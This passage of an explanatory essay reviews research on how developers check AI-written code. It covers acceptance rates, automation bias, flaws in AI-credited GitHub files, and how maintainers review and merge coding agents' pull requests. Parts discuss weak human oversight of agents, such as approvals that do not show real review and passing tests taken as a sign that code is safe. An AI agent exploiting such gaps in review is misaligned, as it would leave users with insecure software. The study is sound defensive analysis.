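DORA, Google's research programme on software development, reports that Google developers who often accepted suggestions submitted more changes and spent less time looking for information, even after adjustment for job level, length of service and several other factors. Developers who search less have fewer chances to find a page that explains a flaw. This may have happened in the file task in Perry's experiment.

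### How long developers look at AI code

The time a developer spends on a suggestion is a more direct measure of scrutiny. In pilot studies for *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), rejections within 0.3 seconds were consistently "blind", meaning the developer dismissed the suggestion without considering it. Someone who rejects an insecure query that quickly avoids the flaw without noticing it.

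Eye-tracking studies have produced different results for writing code and reviewing it. In *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (2022), programmers spent 12% to 16% less time looking at code when they worked with Copilot than when they worked with a human partner. They may have checked it less carefully, although code that is easy to read also takes less time to check.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), researchers told software engineers that some of the code they were reviewing came from an AI. The engineers spent longer on that code but didn't review it more thoroughly. Some changed their approach, concentrating on whether the logic was correct or using the prompt as a guide. A prompt that asks for an order search without mentioning security could easily draw a reviewer's attention away from SQL injection.

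Reviewers can also take longer with no clear benefit to security. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which reviews took substantially longer when reviewers could see AI-written patches. The reviewers evidently didn't ignore the patches, but the delay doesn't show that they found more flaws.

In the study of open-source developers, 75% reported reading every line of AI code, compared with 25% in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*. The open-source developers were experienced and had high standards for their projects, so they may well have been more careful. In screen recordings of 44 of their tasks, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Whether that was enough depends on how much code they had to read and how difficult it was.

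### Two developers with the same acceptance rate

An invented example shows why an acceptance rate can't measure how well someone catches flaws. An assistant gives Lena and Tom the same 100 suggestions, of which 20 are insecure. Each accepts 30:

| | Secure suggestions accepted | Insecure suggestions accepted | Overall acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 24 of 80 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 30% |
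| Tom | 29 of 80 (36%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 30% |

Lena shows no sign of telling secure code from insecure code. One in five of the suggestions she accepts is insecure, the same proportion as in the original 100. Only one of the 30 suggestions Tom accepts is insecure, which is unlikely to be luck. Someone who picked 30 of the 100 at random would get at most one insecure suggestion about four times in 1,000. Yet their employer would see a 30% acceptance rate for both.

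Counting rejected flaws would be misleading too. Lena rejects 14 of the 20 insecure suggestions, which looks like a catch rate of 70%, but she also rejects 70% of the secure ones. A better estimate compares the two acceptance rates:

estimated catch rate = 1 − (share of insecure suggestions accepted ÷ share of secure suggestions accepted)

This gives 0% for Lena and about 86% for Tom.

The estimate assumes that people who don't notice a flaw are as likely to accept an insecure suggestion as a secure one, which won't always be true. A query built by joining strings may be shorter than a prepared statement, and the Google study found that people accept long suggestions less often. People who prefer short code would accept more insecure queries, and the formula would underestimate how many flaws they caught. If the insecure suggestions tended to crash, the formula would count rejections of broken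 code as caught flaws.

Researchers could reduce this problem by preparing secure and insecure versions of the same suggestion and showing each developer one at random. They would also need to follow the accepted code until the developer had finished with it, because a developer who accepts the joined query, notices the problem a minute later and rewrites it has still caught the flaw.

Much of the necessary data already exists inside companies. The records that Jiang and colleagues used include the suggested code, the developer's decision and any changes made before the next suggestion. Someone would still have to judge which suggestions were secure. Static analysers could do some of this, but their mistakes would affect the results.

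Making the same comparison for forums requires a record of the snippets people saw but didn't use, which studies of copied code can't provide. The search experiment by Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags comes closest. Its figures for results and clicks imply that an insecure page got about 2.4 times as many clicks as a secure one. The ratio was almost the same when the researchers moved insecure pages down the results. Participants clicked before seeing the code, so the ratio reflects which pages attracted them and doesn't measure whether they would have caught insecure code.

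In an experiment by Oh and colleagues, participants used insecure code from an AI code-generation tool on 33 of 40 occasions. Calculating a catch rate also requires the rate at which the same people would have accepted secure code, which nobody knows. If that were also 33 out of 40, the formula would give a catch rate of zero.

### Whether automation bias explains the results

Automation bias may not explain those 33 cases, because developers also adopt insecure code without an AI. Acar's forum users did so, and on Oh's SQL task the people who searched the web did as badly as those with the code-generation tool. If developers use insecure forum code because it works and looking for flaws takes extra effort, calling the same behaviour "automation bias" when an AI is involved doesn't explain it.

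To be a useful explanation, automation bias should predict something that inattention and lack of knowledge don't, such as that people will check the same code less carefully if they think a machine wrote it. The evidence so far is against this. Labelling code as AI-written had no clear effect in two experiments, including the one by Singh and colleagues, and in others it led people to look at code for longer or to choose a different patch. Surveys don't suggest that developers are especially trusting of AI either. CIO Dive reports that in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of more than 49,000 developers, more respondents distrusted AI tools than trusted them. But people may use code from a tool they say they distrust.

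Automation bias should also lead people to abandon a correct decision because a tool disagrees, and there are a few cases of this. One security specialist in Oh's study replaced a secure cipher mode with the weak one his tool suggested, and some students in Papotti's study gave up correct patches. But a forum user might also give up a good solution after reading a popular answer that recommends something else. A fair test would present the same bad advice from an AI assistant and from a forum to people who had already written secure code.

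The evidence is better for errors of omission. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, GPT-4's comments covered 42% of the planted problems, and reviewers who started from those comments raised the share to only 50%. They therefore seem to have found about one in seven of the problems GPT-4 missed, while reviewers working without GPT-4 found half of all the problems. This estimate is rough because it mixes an average with a median, and the problems GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people too. Most of them also had nothing to do with security. Still, the reviewers who saw GPT-4's comments concentrated on the lines it mentioned, as one would expect if they took the lack of comments elsewhere as a good sign.

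Forums have no close equivalent to this. A developer might be reassured to see no warning under a Stack Overflow answer, but few would assume that someone had fully checked the code.

Relying on a tool is a bias only when the developer checks its code less carefully than the tool's record justifies. A developer who finds that an assistant's code is secure 99 times out of 100 has good reason to check it less closely than code from a forum where nearly half the relevant snippets are insecure. To show bias, researchers would need to know how often the tool supplies insecure code and how carefully people check it.

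The distinction affects what is likely to help. A security reminder may help developers who defer to a tool less than deciding for themselves before they see its recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* reports that deciding first has reduced over-reliance in other kinds of work. Tufano and colleagues' idea of holding back the AI's comments would allow this in code review. It is harder when the developer has asked the AI to write the code.

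Errors of omission may become more important as tools take on more of the work. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes six levels of autonomy for AI coding systems. At the lowest, a developer approves each suggestion. At the second highest, an agent plans, writes and tests a change, and a person approves only the finished result. Individual suggestions then have no acceptance rate, and a developer may take the agent's passing tests as a sign that nothing is wrong.

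## What reaches real repositories when assistants and agents write the code

The person who approves an agent's finished change may be the last one who could keep the joined query out of the shop's software. If that person misses the flaw, somebody has to find it later in running code. Finding it is different with AI code because there is usually no original to trace it back to.

### Code without an address

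A Stack Overflow answer keeps the same web address, and some developers put that address in a comment beside the code they copied. Verdi and colleagues could use these links to trace vulnerable snippets into GitHub projects and warn the people responsible.

An assistant writes a new version of the shop's query each time someone asks, so two shops could receive the same flaw with different variable names. The only record of either exchange might be a private chat history. When one shop discovers the flaw, there is no forum post to correct and no way to find the other shops that have it.

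The missing address does limited harm, though, because corrections to forum answers seldom reached the copies, and a static analyser can find queries built by joining strings wherever they came from. A company that improves its model also changes the answers to all future requests at once, while forum users have to correct one post at a time. Neither correction repairs queries already in use.

Developers who use the same model might also independently end up with the same flaws. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Code in the Wild* that near-identical insecure templates recur across unrelated projects, which they attribute to shared models. This is plausible, but their detailed results show only that some types of flaw were especially common in code they classified as AI-written.

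The classification is shaky too. In the researchers' own test, which used equal numbers of AI and human files, their detector recognised 72% of the AI files. The published figures imply that it also mislabelled about 29% of the human ones. When they ran it on 1,000 popular GitHub projects, it marked 25% of Java files and 27% of C files as AI-written. It could have produced numbers like those if nobody had used AI at all. (The human test files dated from 2008 to 2010, so the error rate on newer code may be different.)

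Code from coding agents is often easier to trace than code from chat assistants. Many agents sign their commits, which are recorded sets of changes, with an account name, an email address or a "Co-authored-by" line. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) found signatures from 29 tools. A signature identifies the tool, but not what the developer asked for or which other projects received similar code. Code pasted from a chat window has no signature unless the developer adds one.

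Few popular GitHub projects require contributors to disclose AI use. According to research summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects had a policy on AI contributions, and 51% of those policies, or about 60, required disclosure.

### Flaws in code that developers credited to AI

Before agents began signing their commits, researchers had to rely on developers to say which code was AI-generated. Two teams searched GitHub for phrases such as "by GitHub Copilot" and scanned the code they found. The earlier study is *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (Fu, Liang and colleagues, 2023). For the larger one, *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025), Schreiber and Tippe collected 7,703 files in February 2024 and could attribute 7,117 of them.

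| | Fu and colleagues | Schreiber and Tippe |
|---|---|---|
| Files analysed | 733 | 7,117 |
| Tool most often credited | Copilot (92%) | ChatGPT (about 92%) |
| Static analysers | CodeQL and one other per file | CodeQL |
| Python files with a flaw | 29.5% | 16% to 18.5% |
| JavaScript files with a flaw | 24.2% | about 9% |
| All files with a flaw | about 27% | 12.1% |

The gap between the two studies may partly reflect their methods. Fu and colleagues ran a second analyser on every file, which would have found more flaws, although they also removed false alarms by hand. The two teams also selected their files differently. The choice of assistant doesn't seem to explain the gap, since Schreiber and Tippe found flaws in 18.5% of the Python files credited to Copilot and 16.2% of those credited to ChatGPT. The choice of languages isn't the whole explanation either, because the gap appears within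 both Python and JavaScript.

Both studies depend on the small and unusual group of developers who say in their code that an AI tool wrote it. Schreiber and Tippe suspect that students and less experienced programmers are overrepresented in this group. Most of the projects that Fu and colleagues found were small and had few followers. Programmers at a bank, for example, may use the same tools more carefully, or may use them without saying so.

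It is also hard to tell where the AI's code begins and ends. Schreiber and Tippe assumed that it started at the line with the comment, but the first flaw was typically 43 lines below that, and sometimes much further, so a person could easily have written it. When a project's description credited Copilot with the whole program, Fu and colleagues counted every line in its files as AI code.

The analysers also make errors. They would probably miss a flaw like the one that let anyone edit anyone else's profile, and they flag code that no attacker could exploit.

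Neither study scanned comparable human code, so the percentages can't show whether AI code is less secure. They also can't show how well developers catch flaws, because neither study recorded the insecure suggestions that developers rejected or fixed before the code reached the repository.

### How long the problems last

Liu and colleagues could attribute code to AI tools more reliably and follow it over time. They analysed about 302,600 commits signed by five tools, including Copilot, Claude and Cursor, in some 6,300 GitHub projects. They ran static analysers on the code before and after each commit, and counted a problem as new only if it appeared on a line the commit had changed. They then checked whether each new problem was still in the latest version of the project.

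Depending on the tool, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one problem. Of the 484,366 problems, 89% were "code smells", which are signs that code will be hard to maintain, and the other 11% were errors and security flaws combined.

About 23% of the tracked problems were still there at the end, so 77% had gone. The 77% can't serve as a catch rate, because it includes code that somebody deleted or rewrote for an unrelated reason, and nearly all the problems were less serious than a vulnerability. It therefore doesn't show that developers did better than in Verdi's study, where they had corrected 12% of vulnerable forum snippets.

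One case in the paper's total comes from a network tool called hysteria2, where Copilot wrote a system command in a way that would allow command injection if the command included user input. A later commit, which also credited Copilot, removed the risky setting to "improve code security". The command in the paper's example was fixed text, however, so an attacker could not have injected anything. The analyser had flagged a bad habit, and the repair was sensible, but that line may never have put the program's users in danger.

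In the other case, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant in Intel's librealsense project and never defined the constant. The program failed with an error when it reached that line, yet more than three weeks passed before a maintainer added the definition. A flaw that causes no error could last much longer.

### One decision about a whole change

A developer who uses a completion tool sees the joined query when it appears and decides whether to keep it. With an agent, the same developer might ask for an order search and come back to a change that affects eight files and passes its tests. If nobody has read the code while the agent was writing it, the developer reviews the code and decides whether to adopt it in a single step.

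In the invented example from the start, 30 of the assistant's 100 snippets were insecure, and about 19 of those got past both checks. Without the check at adoption, 21 would get through, only slightly more, because that check caught few of them. If the developer also merges the agent's change without a proper review, all 30 get through, over half more than the original 19. Whether the developer properly reviews the change before merging it therefore matters most.

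In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) started with 11,048 closed pull requests by five coding agents. Projects had merged 6,774 and rejected the other 4,274. No human had commented on 1,249 of the pull requests, and by subtraction, projects merged 595 of those.

The researchers then read a sample of the pull requests that had human comments. Among 364 merged ones, 288 (79%) showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or changed the code. In 28 cases the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 28 a reviewer added commits before merging. These interventions usually dealt with missing tests, build settings or the project's own conventions, and seldom with what the code did.

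A pull request merged without comments may not have been reviewed at all, or someone may have read every line and had no objection. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites a study in which the typical pull request had no comments on specific lines, whether an agent or a person had written it. The developer may also have read the code in the agent's window before opening the pull request, which would leave no record on GitHub.

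Rejections are just as hard to interpret. Peralta and colleagues examined 353 and found clear failures by the agent in only 126 (36%), such as failed tests or a reviewer's remark that the change didn't work. Another 110 were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 117 had no visible reason. A joined query works and passes ordinary tests, so even the 126 clear failures aren't evidence that reviewers notice such flaws. A reviewer who does catch the flaw may correct it and merge the result, which would count as a success for the agent in the statistics.

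The records also don't suggest that maintainers accept agents' work without scrutiny. In an earlier comparison, maintainers accepted 84% of Claude Code's pull requests and 91% of those by people. They merged 55% and 59%, respectively, without revision.

Many agents also ask for permission before actions such as running a command. The approval rate for these requests has the same weakness as the acceptance rate for suggestions. Someone who lets an agent install a package has approved the installation but hasn't judged the code that will use it. A developer may approve every request without ever reading the finished change, or may let the agent run uninterrupted and then review the change line by line. To measure oversight, researchers would need to know what people examined before the code was merged, and they can't learn that from counts of approvals or interruptions.

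### When the pull request is about security

If maintainers look harder at security-related changes, the way they handle those pull requests should show it. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, searched 33,596 agent pull requests for words such as "vulnerability" and "password", read the matches, and found 1,293 meant mainly to prevent or fix a security problem. Projects merged 61.5% of those that had closed, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other pull requests.

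Siddiq and colleagues see this as a sign of closer scrutiny, but most of the gap disappears among pull requests with descriptions of similar length:

| Length of description | Security-related, merged | Other, merged |
|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% |
| All | 61.5% | 77.3% |

Three-quarters of the security-related pull requests had long descriptions, compared with 29% of the others, and maintainers were much less likely to merge pull requests with long descriptions. Among those with long descriptions, the merge rates for security-related and other pull requests still differed by about seven percentage points. Description length is only a rough guide to the size of a change, so some of the remaining difference may also be due to size.

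Maintainers merged 61.5% of agents' security-related pull requests, compared with 79.2% of those by people in some of the same projects. Distrust of agents may explain part of the gap, but agents also tend to make large changes, and the researchers didn't adjust the comparison for size.

The agents' security-related pull requests stayed open for a median of 3.9 hours, compared with about seven minutes for their other pull requests. They also attracted more comments, an average of 2.5 compared with 1.0. Seven minutes seems very short for a review, but the figure partly reflects how one project works, since that project supplied more than a quarter of all the agent pull requests. It also excludes any reading the developer did before the pull request was opened.

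All of these pull requests were explicitly described as security-related. The agent's new order search wouldn't be among them, since it is an ordinary feature and its author doesn't know it contains a flaw. A maintainer could scrutinise every change labelled "security fix" and still approve the joined query. The researchers also didn't check whether the security-related changes were secure, so we can't tell from the merge rates whether the extra attention found any problems.

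Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel (2026), in *Who Said CVE?*, examined who mentions known vulnerabilities and weaknesses in pull requests. Across about 2,800 projects, bots made 5,345 references to standard identifiers such as CVE numbers, people made 2,302, and coding agents made 90.

Dependabot, the busiest bot, proposes an update when an outside package has a known vulnerability. In a sample of 70 pull requests that the researchers read, 47 were updates of this kind and only 12 were direct fixes, so the results don't show that bots now find most security flaws. The agents' low total is also weak evidence of how often they raise security, because the team collected other people's pull requests only if they contained one of the labels.

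This count would miss comments such as "this query is open to SQL injection", which identify a flaw without using a label and are the ones that matter most here. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026) is a later plan by the same researchers to include such comments. The plan is to scan the code before and after each change, which should show whether people's remarks correspond to flaws that an analyser can detect.

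### Agents that test and repair their own work

This focus on human readers is arguably out of date. Unlike a forum answer, an agent can test the query it writes, scan it for known flaws and correct it before anyone sees it. If it does this well, it supplies insecure code less often, and a careless reviewer has fewer flaws to miss.

Of the agents' 1,293 security-related pull requests, 755 involved testing and 434 involved input validation, the kind of check that would have stopped employees from buying a negative number of days off. Many of the changes strengthened a program's security in general rather than fixing a specific vulnerability.

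Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, compared 1,454 agent pull requests with human ones from the same projects. Contrary to their expectation, they found, using their tool, that agents left a smaller share of their changes without matching evidence of testing than humans did. The gap ranged from 3 to 13 percentage points, depending on the kind of test.

This is weak evidence, because the tool used an AI model to judge most of the categories and agreed with human judgements only 4% to 60% of the time, below the researchers' minimum of 80%. The two human judges hardly agreed with each other either. One category used a fixed rule, which checked for a unit test accompanying the changed code. In that category, the agents' advantage was no longer clear once the researchers accounted for the size of the change, linked issues and whether the change included test files. The agents may simply have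 presented their work better.

Code can also have tests that don't expose the flaw. An agent that doesn't guard against SQL injection when writing the order search may not test for it either. To expose the flaw, a test has to log in as Maria, enter the attack from the first example and check that no other customer's orders come back. Any current agent can write that test if asked.

Repair also seems to depend on whether the assistant sees a scanner's findings. Fu and colleagues gave Copilot Chat the flawed code they had found and asked it to fix the problems. It corrected 19.3% with the standard "fix" command and 55.5% when they added the static analyser's warning. Newer models would very probably do better on both, but the gap suggests why an agent that runs a scanner has an advantage over one that only reviews its own work.

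If agents repair most of their flaws in this way, developers will end up with safer code than they got from forums, but they may not catch a larger share of flaws themselves. They could even catch a smaller share, since the flaws that an agent's tests and scans miss are likely to be the hardest to see.

### What a person can still judge

Volume is the biggest obstacle to relying on people to review code. Liu and colleagues give the extreme example of a compiler project in which Anthropic used Claude to add nearly 500,000 lines in a few weeks. Reading that much code at 500 lines an hour would take about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work.

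Smaller increases can do damage too. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week for 20 changes, each with one insecure snippet, and catches 30% of the snippets, so 14 get through. The team then starts using agents and produces 60 such changes a week. The reviewer now has ten minutes for each change instead of 30, and the catch rate falls to 15%. Now 51 insecure snippets get through, more than three and a half times as many as before, though the team produces only three times as much code. These figures are invented, but Paul and colleagues found that longer reviews in Chromium OS caught more security flaws.

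Each AI change may also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI code than for human code. In the paper's own survey of 239 practitioners, respondents were willing to spend time on a change if it had a limited scope, a clear reason and evidence beyond the automated tests, and if somebody would answer questions and take responsibility for the code after the merge. This suggests that they don't reject AI contributions on principle.

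Asking agents for smaller changes would help reviewers understand each one, but it wouldn't reduce the total amount of code. If a team can't read everything carefully, it has to choose which code people should review.

Human reviewers are most useful when judging a change requires knowledge that isn't in the changed code. A reviewer at an online shop may know that support staff are allowed to see customers' addresses but not their payment details, or that a colleague has already written a function that returns only the logged-in customer's orders. An agent that hasn't found that function might write its own version without that restriction.

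Reviewers do supply this kind of knowledge. Farrag analysed 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. In one case, an agent wrote documentation for a function, and the reviewer pointed out that people more commonly used a different function. The true share is probably higher, because the method missed many such references. Reviewers did much the same for people's pull requests, so agents aren't unusual in needing this help.

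A person can also decide whether the order search should exist in this form, what data it may return and whether it needs the three new packages the agent installed. These decisions take less time than reading every line, and they affect how much harm a missed flaw could do. If the program's database account can read only the order table, for instance, an attacker who exploits the joined query can't use it to read the payment details.

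Searching line by line for queries built by joining strings is a poor use of a human reviewer's time. A static analyser can check every change for such queries, and the team can set it to block the merge until someone fixes the problem. An AI reviewer may find some context-dependent flaws that people miss, though it also struggles with context.

A separate security review makes sense for changes that affect logins, payments or personal data. The reviewer would know to look for security problems, which made a large difference in the experiments by Braz and colleagues. Some practitioners surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* suggested similar rules, such as sending a change to the person responsible for that part of the program and asking for evidence suited to the risk. But the team would need a reliable way to choose which changes get this review. If it relied on the agent's description,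 the order search might be labelled "improve product search" and never reach the security reviewer.

Security tests avoid part of this problem when the team writes them independently of the agent. Someone at the shop could write the SQL injection test in perhaps half an hour. The test would then run on every later change to the order search, whether a person or an agent made it, and would take no more of the reviewer's time in a week with 60 changes than in a week with 20.
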